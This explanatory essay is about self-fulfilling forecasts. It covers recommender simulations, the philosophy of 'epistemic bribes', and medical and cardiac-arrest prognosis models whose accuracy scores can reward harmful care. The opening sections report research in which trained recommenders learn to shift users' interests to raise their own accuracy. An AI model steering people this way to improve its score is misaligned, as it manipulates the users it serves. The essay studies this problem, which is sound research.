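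Part of this could be a side effect of better predictions, since a website that accurately predicts what people like will show them more of it and so strengthen their interests. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same accuracy. Those from population-based training had changed users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This supports the idea that selection favored influence, at least among the more accurate networks.

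The simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real website, because the researchers programmed users to respond to articles. Users changed under ordinary training too, and selection only made the change faster or larger. The method also replaced networks far more often than a company would replace its deployed models. In the two smaller tests, Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving programs between environments, so that one program's influence made another's task easier. This didn't work well for the news recommender, and they don't offer a tested alternative.

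### How much influence does a forecaster have?

An algorithm can learn to exploit only the influence it has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. For a search engine, the actions might be small changes to the order of results, and the behavior might be whether people click a particular link.

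Usually only the firm can try these actions on everybody, but an outsider can estimate a lower limit on the firm's performative power. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 40% of users click on a link when it is first and 25% when it is second. If the link's position is random, the difference of 15 percentage points is the causal effect of position. A firm that can swap the two results therefore has a performative power of at least 15 points, provided that one user's results don't affect another user's clicks. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to run a randomized experiment of this kind on search results.

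If a link's position affects whether people click it, a ranking system that predicts clicks and puts the link most likely to be clicked first will partly fulfill its own prediction. But the experiment measures how much a search engine could influence people, not whether its training rewarded it for doing so.

An algorithm with little power over an outcome can gain little by influencing it. Treutlein and Hudson analyze a simple prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. Each trader tries to maximize their score under a proper scoring rule. If the rule is squared error and the event's chance moves half as far as the published forecast, a trader with 1% of the weight would misstate the chance by at most a quarter of a percentage point. If every trader is small, the market's forecast will be close to self-consistent. One very large trader could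 still distort it, and the small traders would then be more accurate than the market as a whole.

Neither the search experiment nor Krueger and colleagues' simulations show that a deployed forecaster has steered outcomes to improve its score. To show that, the owner would have to vary the forecasts at random to see whether they change outcomes. The owner would also have to train similar models with and without credit for those changes, as Krueger and colleagues did, to see whether the credit made the models more influential. Influence alone isn't enough evidence, because the policing models reinforced their own forecasts although nothing in their training rewarded them for changing where officers went. The most promising systems to test would probably be recommenders that learn by trial and error from live clicks, since they have strong influence, fast feedback and a training method that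 can reward influence.

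## Is it rational to adopt a belief because holding it would make it accurate?

An algorithm that learned to steer outcomes would only be doing what it was trained to do. People's expectations can also affect events, as when an athlete performs better because she expects to win. If she knows this, is it rational for her to expect to win because that expectation would then probably be correct? Philosophers have debated such questions for their own sake, in effect treating a degree of belief as a private forecast that can influence the event it predicts.

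Many of them start from *accuracy-first epistemology*, the view that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that rational degrees of belief are those that best serve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* uses the name *veritism* for the claim that accuracy is the only thing of final epistemic value. On this view, other virtues of a belief, such as fitting the evidence, matter because they promote accuracy.

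The view can explain some familiar rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) describe a forecaster, Bojan, who is 40% confident that it will rain next week and 40% confident that it won't. One belief will miss by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so his average squared error will be 0.26 whether or not it rains. If he raised both to 50%, it would be 0.25. Bojan can therefore work out, without any evidence about the weather, that this change would make him more accurate.

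This argument assumes that Bojan's beliefs don't affect the rain. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what happens when beliefs do affect the facts.

### Three cases

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, quote three of Greaves's cases in full. In one of them, *Leap*, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence improves his chance of success, and if he jumps with a degree of belief x that he will succeed, that chance is exactly x.

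Every degree of belief therefore matches the chance that results from holding it. But the expected squared error of a belief x is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero only at 0% and 100%. Bob can guarantee a perfect score by being certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he won't.

In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she can't hide what she thinks. If her confidence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only 50% confidence matches the chance it produces, and it also has the lowest expected error, 0.25. If Alice were 40% confident, her chance would be 60% and her expected error 0.28. Greaves thinks Alice must be 50% confident.

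In *Imps*, Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If Emily's degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. The table assumes that she matches her beliefs about those ten to their chances:

| Emily's belief that the visible child is there | Chance that each of the others comes out | Squared error about the visible child | Expected squared error about the other ten | Total |
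|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily gets the lowest total inaccuracy by denying that there is a child in front of her. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", and most people feel that a rational person would refuse it.

### Belief as a choice

The argument for taking the bribe treats a belief as something Emily can choose. If only accuracy matters, and a rational person chooses whatever has the best expected result, she should stop believing that the child she sees is there.

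Greaves considered several versions of this approach, modeled on theories of practical choice. In a *causal* version, a belief's value depends on what would happen if the person adopted it. In an *evidential* version, it depends on how likely each outcome is given that the person adopts it. The two versions differ when a belief is a sign of something without causing it.

Suppose half of all jumpers have a gene that gives them a 90% chance of clearing the chasm and also tends to make them 90% confident. The other half have a 50% chance and tend to be 50% confident. Confidence itself has no effect on the jump. The evidential version favors 90%, because people who are 90% confident have an expected error of only 0.09. The causal version favors 70% for a jumper who doesn't know whether he has the gene, because 70% is his overall chance and becoming more confident wouldn't give him the gene.

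In *Imps*, Emily's belief does cause the outcome, so she should take the bribe under both versions. Joyce and Weatherson say *Imps* is the only one of Greaves's cases that poses a problem for every form of the approach she discusses.

### Counting all of Emily's beliefs

Joyce and Weatherson think that even someone who cares only about total accuracy should refuse the bribe, because the calculation leaves out most of Emily's beliefs. If she is certain that the visible child is absent and that the first summerhouse child will come out, she must also be certain that they won't both be outdoors. That is another mistake, which the table omits.

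There are 2,048 possible combinations of the eleven children being indoors or outdoors. If Emily takes the bribe, she becomes certain of the combination in which the ten are outside and the visible child isn't, when in fact all eleven are outside. She will be completely right about any statement that is true in both combinations or false in both, and completely wrong about any statement that is true in only one of them. Exactly half of all the statements about who is outdoors are true in only one.

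| Statements counted | Average squared error if she refuses | Average squared error if she takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| The original eleven | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Every statement about who is outdoors | 0.25 | 0.50 |

An average error of 0.5 is the worst possible for anyone whose probabilities are consistent with each other. Joyce and Weatherson prove that accepting the bribe is also a bad deal under a wide class of other proper scoring rules, and that promising Emily more summerhouse children wouldn't change that.

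Joyce and Weatherson give an ordinary example in which an accuracy score misleads because it leaves out statements that nobody would bother to make. Ankita forecasts a single storm, with a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm arrives on Thursday. Ankita's squared errors for the separate days add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so Bojan's forecast scores as more accurate, although only Ankita knew that a storm was coming.

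Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that meteorologists often score forecasts day by day. Anyone who grades a forecaster on a fixed list of questions, as forecasting tournaments do, uses Greaves's method of counting and would reward the bribe.

The paper also points out that its result covers only bribes that require a person to become certain of a completely specific falsehood. Suppose Ankita knows that one event has a 90% chance and another, independent event has a 50% chance, and her confidence in each matches. If she raises her confidence in the first to 91%, the second will become certain, and she can believe that too. The bribe makes her first belief only slightly inaccurate, and her expected error, averaged over the four combinations of outcomes, falls from about 0.15 to 0.05.

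Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to have a full answer to this bribe. They doubt that anyone could accept it, and they find it less obvious that Ankita should refuse. They also suggest that accuracy-first philosophers want beliefs that *constitute* being accurate now, not beliefs that *cause* accuracy later. It isn't clear that this distinction solves the problem, since Ankita's belief in the second event would be accurate as soon as she adopted it.

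### Should beliefs fit the world?

Konek and Levinstein separate the act of adopting a degree of belief from the state of having it. They consider an act good if it changes the world in a way the person wants, and a belief good if it represents the world accurately. They therefore reject the idea that rationality is about which belief to adopt.

Their distinction comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't fix by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the shopping list and beliefs are like the detective's record. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

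On this view, taking the bribe might be the best thing for Emily to *do* if she cares only about accuracy, but she would be irrational to *be* in the state it leads to. Konek and Levinstein compare Emily to someone who has good evidence that a partner is cheating. That person might be happier if she could persuade herself otherwise, but that wouldn't make the comforting belief rational.

Konek and Levinstein add that many acts affect the accuracy of beliefs without being epistemically rational or irrational. Building the Large Hadron Collider has made people's beliefs about physics more accurate, and reading your sister's diary might do the same for your beliefs about her, but leaving the diary alone isn't epistemically irrational. They see no reason to treat the act of adopting a belief differently.

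They judge a person's beliefs by asking whether she should expect different beliefs to be more accurate, given the world as it is now that she holds her current ones. Emily's evidence shows a child in front of her, so she is rational only if she is certain that the child is there. Alice is rational only if her degree of belief is 50%. Bob is rational at any degree of belief, because whichever one he has will match his chance.

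Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that philosophers have conflated two projects, but they draw a more destructive conclusion. They think propriety, a norm nearly everyone in the field accepts, can't be true as part of epistemic decision theory as they understand it. *Leap* illustrates the difficulty. If Bob is 50% confident and compares acts, he should expect to be more accurate by becoming certain, even though squared error is a strictly proper rule.

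An obvious objection to Konek and Levinstein's view is that it can require Emily to keep beliefs she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. They answer by comparing forming beliefs to choosing a birthday present. If all that mattered was how well the present matched your partner's desires, you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants will probably produce a worse match, but it's a better way to choose a present. They think rational beliefs should achieve accuracy in the same way, by fitting the facts.

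Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and is certain that the visible child is absent. By her own degrees of belief, she is right about everything, so she has no reason to prefer other beliefs. To call her irrational, Konek and Levinstein add the principle that she should judge accuracy by the chances her evidence reveals, even if her own beliefs disagree with them. They defend this principle on the grounds that estimates matching the known chances can be expected to be more accurate.

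But they acknowledge that a bribe could require false beliefs about the chances themselves, and that their principle would then give the wrong answer. So it's doubtful that their distinction between acts and states can by itself explain why Emily should respect her evidence.

### When no belief fits

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) raised a different problem for accuracy-first epistemology. Konek and Levinstein give a version in which Alice's boss will definitely promote her if she is less than 50% confident of being promoted, and definitely won't otherwise. No degree of belief she could hold matches her chance of promotion, just as no forecast matches a patient's risk when the nurse visits only patients whose forecast risk is 50% or more.

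If Alice treats belief as a choice, her most accurate option is to hold probabilities that add up to 150%. Suppose she is 50% confident that she will be promoted and 50% confident that she won't be. She won't be, and her two squared errors add up to 0.5. If she instead becomes 100% confident that she won't be promoted, while remaining 50% confident that she will, they add up to only 0.25, and no other combination does better. The same concern for accuracy led Bojan to make his probabilities add up to 100%. Caie used cases like Alice's to argue that accuracy can require breaking the rules of probability.

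Konek and Levinstein avoid this conclusion, but their standard makes Alice irrational whatever she believes, because she always has evidence that some other belief state would be more accurate. One might object that rationality can't require the impossible.

One reply is that practical rationality also sometimes leaves a person with no rational option. Suppose Betsy has to push one of two buttons that can detect her preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, the first pays $10 and the second pays nothing. So she should give up any preference she has, and if she has none, she should prefer the first button. The example shows that beliefs aren't a special case, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Betsy must have a rational option too.

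### Trading one belief against another

Joyce and Weatherson both allow accuracy in one belief to compensate for inaccuracy in another, and disagree only about whether Emily's bribe is a good deal. Berker (2013) thinks in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that allowing this kind of trade-off is a mistake.

Berker compares accuracy-first epistemology with moral theories such as utilitarianism, which judge acts by how much good they produce. These theories almost always allow harming one person to bring larger benefits to others. If beliefs worked the same way, a person could be justified in holding one belief because it helped her to have true beliefs about other things. Berker argues that even philosophers who favor this approach would reject some of these trade-offs, so they should give it up. He recognizes that defenders of the moral theories have found ways to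 forbid particular trade-offs, but he argues that these don't solve the problem for beliefs.

Joyce and Weatherson think Berker's principle is too strong. When Bojan raises both of his probabilities from 40% to 50%, he makes one of them less accurate. If it rains, for example, he will be more confident than before in the false claim that it won't. A strict ban on sacrificing one belief's accuracy to improve total accuracy would therefore allow him to refuse the change, and they think he would be wrong to.

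Berker could reply that something else is wrong with Bojan's probabilities, for example that no evidence could support them. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that every argument against Bojan depends on how his beliefs perform together, but they admit they haven't checked every such argument.

The objection to trade-offs also doesn't explain every puzzle in Greaves's cases. In *Leap*, Bob has only one belief at stake, so he faces no trade-off. And if beliefs had no effect on the facts, a deliberate mistake wouldn't lower the expected sum of squared errors, because squared error is a proper scoring rule. Emily faces a trade-off only because her belief about one child changes what the other ten do.

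### Beliefs that are also decisions

Some beliefs that make themselves true seem ordinary. Someone reading a menu thinks, "I'll have the soup", and orders it. She didn't need evidence that she would order soup, and if she had thought "I'll have the salad", that would have come true instead.

The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that an intention is a belief that holding it would make accurate. Before a person decides what to do, several incompatible beliefs about her next act would each be true if she adopted it. The evidence she has so far doesn't force her to choose one of them, so she can believe whichever she likes without being wrong. She adopts the one she wants to be true, knowing that it will lead her to act accordingly. On this account, an intention has both directions of fit, because it represents what she will do and also gets her to do it.

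A well-known objection is that people can intend to do things without believing they will succeed. Donald Davidson's example is a man who presses hard with his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but has no confidence that the last one will be legible. A defender of Velleman could reply that the man has decided only to press hard, and that ten copies are his goal. But this reply makes Bob's case harder to classify because, although Bob can decide to jump, reaching the other side doesn't normally seem like something he can decide.

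Abram Demski, who wrote the story about the Predict-O-Matic, has described a more general theory called fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which treats all choice as selection among self-consistent beliefs. An agent finds every p for which p = R(p), then adopts the one whose outcome it likes best. The diner has two such beliefs, one for soup and one for salad, and adopts the one for the dish they prefer.

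Under FixDT, Bob should be certain that he will clear the chasm if he wants to survive. Alice might like to be certain that she won't be promoted, since her boss would then promote her, but that belief would be false. The only credence FixDT allows her is 50%. Emily has to keep believing that the child she sees is there, because her beliefs can't make the child disappear. Accuracy limits which beliefs they can adopt, and they choose among those according to their preferences, so nobody adopts a belief *in order to* be accurate.

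FixDT gives no answer when no belief is self-consistent, as with Alice's all-or-nothing boss. It also relies on the agent being right about R. If Bob overestimates how much confidence improves his jump, he will make himself certain of success, jump and fall. He couldn't detect the mistake from his own certainty, so he would need other evidence about how confidence affects jumping.

### Promoting accuracy or respecting it

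Someone who wants to *promote* accuracy welcomes any closer match between beliefs and facts, even if it comes from changing the facts. Someone who *respects* accuracy fits her beliefs to the facts, including facts about what those beliefs will cause, but doesn't count it as an achievement when the facts change to fit her beliefs.

*Imps* is strong evidence for respecting accuracy rather than promoting it. Joyce and Weatherson's calculation gives promoters a reason to refuse Greaves's bribe, but it seems to be the wrong reason. Emily should believe in the child because she can see it, even if someone found a bribe large enough to pass their test. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, however, defends a view close to the accuracy-promoting one against norms such as believing what is in fact likely given your evidence, and replies to the objection about bribes.

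But if Bob only has to respect accuracy, he may have any degree of confidence that he will succeed. If he has to promote accuracy, he must be either certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and the two are equally good by that standard. He has an excellent reason to prefer being certain of success, but that reason is his desire to reach the other side, not accuracy.

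## What does a record of correct forecasts tell a decision-maker?

Bob, at the edge of the chasm, knows that his confidence affects his jump, but people who rely on someone else's forecasts often don't know whether those forecasts affect the outcome. A police captain or hospital manager may have little more than a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. If most of the forecasts came true, it seems reasonable to trust the next one more.

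A record of correct rain forecasts is evidence of skill, because the forecasts don't affect whether it rains. When a forecast can influence the event, a good record may still reflect skill, but a forecaster with no skill can have one too.

### Errors without error signals

When a forecast turns out wrong, people usually ask why. King and Mertens call the mismatch between forecast and outcome an *error signal*, and they think self-fulfilling forecasts are especially troubling because they don't produce one. If a forecast makes itself come true, nothing prompts anyone to check how the forecaster made it or what people did with it.

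They imagine two police captains in the same city. Every day, the city's data scientists send each captain a list of areas where they forecast a high crime rate, and both captains believe the lists. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the listed areas. Captain Rotation sends the usual number, but uses the lists to rotate her officers through the difficult areas. Then a bug in a software update makes the lists essentially random.

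With the figures from the earlier two-neighborhood example, if Captain Deployment doubles the patrols in the listed areas, she will record 50 crimes a month there and 30 elsewhere, and will conclude that the lists are excellent. Captain Rotation will record about 30 everywhere. She can see that something is wrong and may complain to the data scientists or stop using the lists.

King and Mertens add a third captain, who keeps officers away from the listed areas to reduce stress. Hardly any officers are there to record crimes, so the forecasts fail. She has also distorted the crime figures, but the failure at least gives her a reason to investigate.

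Captain Deployment will probably rely on the lists more heavily next month. King and Mertens call this a *credibility feedback loop*. Her trust in the forecasts can grow while they stay as random as before, whereas in the policing simulations described earlier, recorded crimes altered the next forecasts. If she originally believed the lists because of a prejudice about certain neighborhoods, the crime figures will seem to confirm that prejudice too.

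Probability forecasts can leave more evidence of their influence on outcomes. If a forecast of 60% raises an event's chance to 75%, a calibration check over a long series of cases will show that the event happens more often than forecast. This evidence disappears if the forecast is self-consistent, or after someone retrains the model on the new outcomes. King and Mertens's argument is therefore strongest for yes-or-no forecasts, lists like the captains', and models that their owners keep up to date.

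### Who answers for the outcome?

Even if someone asks questions, it may be hard to find anyone who can answer them. King and Mertens trace this to a *process mistake*, their term for treating something as beyond your influence when your own project affects it.

The borrower's high risk estimate led to a higher interest rate, and then to default. The model's developer can say that she only predicted the default and has nothing to do with interest rates. The loan officer can say that he raised the rate because he expected a default and didn't want to cause one. Both may be sincere. Part of the problem is the usual difficulty of dividing blame among many people, but King and Mertens think the deeper problem is that both employees see the default as something that was going to happen anyway, so neither sees a need to justify it.

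King and Mertens also criticize the management advice to keep the statisticians who build models apart from the managers who use them. A statistician who never learns what managers did with her forecasts is unlikely to notice when the forecasts change the outcome.

Some self-fulfilling forecasts involve no such mistake. A dishonest captain might order extra patrols because they will make the lists look right. Doctors who withdraw life support after a bad prognosis know the patient will die. In these cases somebody can be held responsible for the outcome, but the outcome still provides no evidence that the forecast was right.

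### How harmful care can make a model look accurate

Medical models show how badly a record can mislead, because hospitals routinely grade their forecasts and doctors routinely act on them. In an example with invented figures, a model flags 100 of 200 patients as high-risk. Under the usual treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would die.

Medical researchers often grade a model by how well it ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

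Under the usual treatment there are 60 deaths and 140 survivors, which makes 8,400 possible pairs. The model ranks 4,500 of them correctly, because it flagged the patient who died and not the survivor. Another 3,400 are ties. The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74. The same calculation gives very different results if doctors act on the flags:

| Care for flagged patients | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the 100 others | AUC |
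|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 50 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Doctors stop treating them | 80 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Doctors treat them better | 15 | 10 | 0.56 |

Stopping treatment kills 30 more people but makes the model look much better. Treating the flagged patients better saves 35 people but makes the model look only slightly better than guessing. A manager who saw only the last column might keep using the model in the first case and scrap it in the second. Without the model's flags, patients would lose the better treatment and 35 more of them would die.

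Squared error does not distinguish the rows. If the model gave flagged patients a 50% risk and the others 10%, its average squared error would be 0.17 in all of them, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the outcome occurs.

Calibration helps at first, because a manager would see that 80% or 15% of the flagged patients died instead of the predicted 50%, and could ask why. But suppose the hospital stops treating flagged patients and then retrains the model on the results. The retrained model will give flagged patients an 80% risk, and 80% will die. It will be well calibrated and have an AUC of 0.85, but its record will not show that 30 of the deaths were avoidable.

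### When does a rising AUC mean harm?

This isn't specific to the invented numbers. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove general results for a simple hospital with one treatment and a model that uses one yes-or-no feature of each patient. Before adopting the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. This definition is statistical, unlike the causal one in the rest of this discussion.

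Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone and now reserves treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient, the AUC can't fall, even though the patients who lose the treatment do worse. Only their care has changed, and they already had the worse outlook, so the gap between the two groups widens and the groups become easier to rank.

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was before it was used. A developer could test it on old records from several hospitals, find it highly accurate every time, and still not know whether using it would help patients.

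van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical cancer center that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of pointless radiotherapy. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. People with slow-growing tumors tend to live longer, so the center gives radiotherapy only to them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center treats exactly the wrong patients.

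As an invented example, suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumors and leaves it at 60% for the others. If the two groups are the same size and the center stops treating the fast-growing tumors, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Because only one group's care changes in this setting, someone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether the new one did harm:

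| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at highest risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at highest risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the last row. Giving flagged patients an additional treatment that nobody received before belongs in the first.

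van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with a range of treatment effects. Harmful policies with a rising AUC appeared without extreme effects, and without large differences in how well the treatment worked for the two groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The theory leaves out that real models use many features and that doctors were already treating different patients differently before the model was introduced. In practice, several groups may gain or lose at once, so a hospital shouldn't use the table to audit a model. But if a higher AUC can mean either harm or benefit even in a setting this simple, it can't be a general sign that a model is safe to use.

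Their other main result is about models that are calibrated on the old records and stay calibrated after doctors start using them. Such a model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect, so in this setting it made no difference to anyone's survival.

van Amsterdam and colleagues describe such models as useless for treatment decisions. They could still be useful for planning how many beds a ward needs, or for telling families what to expect. A model with more features could also stay calibrated by coincidence. Among patients given a 50% risk, for example, the new policy might save ten people and kill ten others.

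They add that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. Monitoring only predictive performance could miss the harm in the radiotherapy case.

### Predicting death after cardiac arrest

Decisions about patients in a coma are the clearest real example, because the forecast can affect whether the patient lives. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional patient, Hans, who is 62 when his heart suddenly stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he doesn't wake up. Tests suggest that if he ever regains consciousness, his quality of life will be extremely poor. The doctors and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies.

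When doctors stop treatment because of a bad prognosis, the hospital's records show a bad prognosis followed by a bad outcome, whether or not the prognosis was right. Mistakenly good prognoses are easy to see, because doctors continue treatment when the tests look good and find out if the patient never wakes.

Mertens and colleagues are concerned that doctors can't learn from the result of withdrawing life support from Hans. This applies to correct prognoses as well as mistaken ones, because nobody can tell which are which. The decision may still have been the best one given the evidence, and Mertens and colleagues don't claim it was wrong.

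The effect can make a test look much more reliable than it is. One common test checks whether the brain responds when doctors stimulate a nerve electrically. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%, meaning that the test wrongly indicates a poor outcome for about 8 in every 100 patients who would recover. If doctors withdrew life support after every such result, those 8 patients would die. The other 92 would recover, but none of them had a test indicating a poor outcome, so the false positive rate calculated from the records would be zero.

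The hidden mistakes can then spread to new tests. If researchers grade a new test against deaths that resulted from using the old one, the new test scores better for repeating the old test's errors. A machine-learning program trained on the same records will also learn to repeat them. Researchers could reduce the problem by withholding experimental test results from the doctors who decide on treatment, but Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported doing so.

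Mertens and colleagues also suspect that doctors may become more pessimistic over time, because they regularly see patients who survive in a terrible state after an optimistic prognosis but never see the recoveries that a pessimistic prognosis prevented. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths from one center's records. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have treated some of them less aggressively. For each case, three or four experts independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

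In 64% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more. This doesn't mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases, but all of them did so for only 18 patients.

The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. They had also spent their careers learning from the same one-sided feedback that Mertens and colleagues describe. The timing of the withdrawals suggests that some patients might have woken later. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the survivors who woke took more than 91 hours to do so. The patients who died were generally in worse condition, though, so they might not have followed the same pattern.

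A better test is to follow patients whose doctors didn't withdraw treatment. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All had been in a coma for at least three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

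Single warning signs were unreliable in the first week. Missing eye reflexes wrongly indicated a poor outcome in 5 of the 29 patients who had the test and later did well. A severely abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity did so in 2 of 19 such patients. By the end of the second week, the latest eye reflex results were wrong for 1 of 33, and the latest brain recordings were wrong for none of 20.

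Combinations of tests did better. None of the sixteen patients with at least two unfavorable results at two weeks had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about one in five by the usual statistical standard. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy in which withdrawal played little or no part, and no recommended pair of tests produced a false alarm.

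Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. This is only partly reassuring, because if doctors use test results to decide when to stop, the patients they stop treating will have bad results whether or not the tests are reliable. The comparison is still informative because other patients with similar results kept receiving treatment and did badly anyway.

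*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides similar evidence from a center that kept some patients on life support despite poor test results. None of them had an unexpected late recovery during long-term follow-up.

Together, these studies suggest that a pessimistic prognosis is usually right if it comes late and rests on several tests. The danger is greater when doctors act early or on weak evidence, as some do. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes hospital records in which doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis. In Goetze and colleagues' study, fewer than a quarter of the patients who did poorly had two unfavorable results, so uncertain cases are common.

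### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people heed a warning and prevent the predicted harm, the forecast turns out wrong, and the forecaster can lose credibility. Scholars call this the *prophet's paradox*. In the Bible, for example, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives.

Suppose an engineer correctly says that a levee has an 80% chance of failing this winter. The town reinforces it, and the chance drops to 5%. Her forecast now has an expected squared error of 0.61, while a rival who knew nothing about levees and said 5% has an expected error of about 0.05. The rival has the better record only because the town ignored him. If it had believed him and done nothing, the chance would have stayed at 80% and his expected error would have been 0.72.

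Forecasters and officials who foresee this may decide not to give a warning, or not to pay for precautions. The economist Alex Tabarrok has described this as a problem for politicians, who can expect little thanks for preventing a disaster that voters never see. But a mayor who ignores a warning will probably be voted out if half the town is then destroyed. People may also value the precaution for its own sake. A student who studies harder because her teacher predicted that she would fail might be grateful when she passes, even though the teacher was wrong. So the paradox doesn't show that forecasters generally warn too little.

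Whether a forecast looks correct can depend on when someone checks it. Suppose a famous investor calls a class of companies overvalued. Her followers sell, and within a month prices have fallen as she predicted. The funds that specialize in these companies now have less money, so they buy only the most promising ones. After five years their returns have risen, and her forecast looks wrong.

Medical models have the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues credit earlier researchers with noticing that a model's performance can decline because doctors use it. Those researchers include Matthew Lenert and two colleagues, who described prognostic models as "victims of their own success" in the title of a 2019 paper. In the invented hospital, better treatment for flagged patients lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.56.

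Hospitals can misread such a decline. Poor performance might mean that a model never worked well, or that doctors acted on its warnings in time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the second explanation may apply to results like those of a 2021 evaluation of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but they offer no evidence that it does. A vendor could also use this explanation to excuse a bad product.

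Updating the model can make things worse, as James Liley and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper "Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias". In the invented hospital, suppose doctors give the better treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Patients with a predicted risk of 50% receive it, and 15 in 100 die. The hospital retrains the model, which now gives such patients a risk of 15%. Doctors stop giving them the better treatment, and 50 in 100 die. The cycle then repeats. Each new model correctly describes what happened under the previous one, but every second model leads to 35 more deaths per 100 of these patients.

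### What a record does establish

If events given an 80% chance have happened about 80% of the time, someone who relied on those forecasts would have known what to expect, whatever caused the events. This is still enough for some purposes. For example, a manager planning staffing for a ward can use the retrained model's forecast that 80 of the flagged patients will die, provided that doctors continue to withhold treatment from them.

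A doctor deciding whether to treat those patients needs to know that 80 would die without treatment, 50 with the usual treatment and 15 with a better one. The record contains only the first number, and it would look the same if the treatment were useless. To learn the other two, the doctor needs some way of seeing what happens when people respond differently.

The record also depends on how people were using the forecasts at the time. The navigation app's estimate for the country road, for example, was accurate until 600 drivers followed it. An excellent record from years when nobody acted on the forecasts is good evidence of skill at predicting events that the forecasts didn't affect. It's weaker evidence about what will happen once a government or a hospital starts to act on every forecast.

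These difficulties hardly matter when forecasts have little influence. Suppose a forecaster gave half of a set of events an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, and both forecasts were calibrated. Events in the first group then happened 60 percentage points more often than events in the second. If a forecast can't change an event's chance by more than two points in either direction, the gap would have been at least 56 points without any forecasts, so nearly all of it must come from the forecaster's knowledge of the events.

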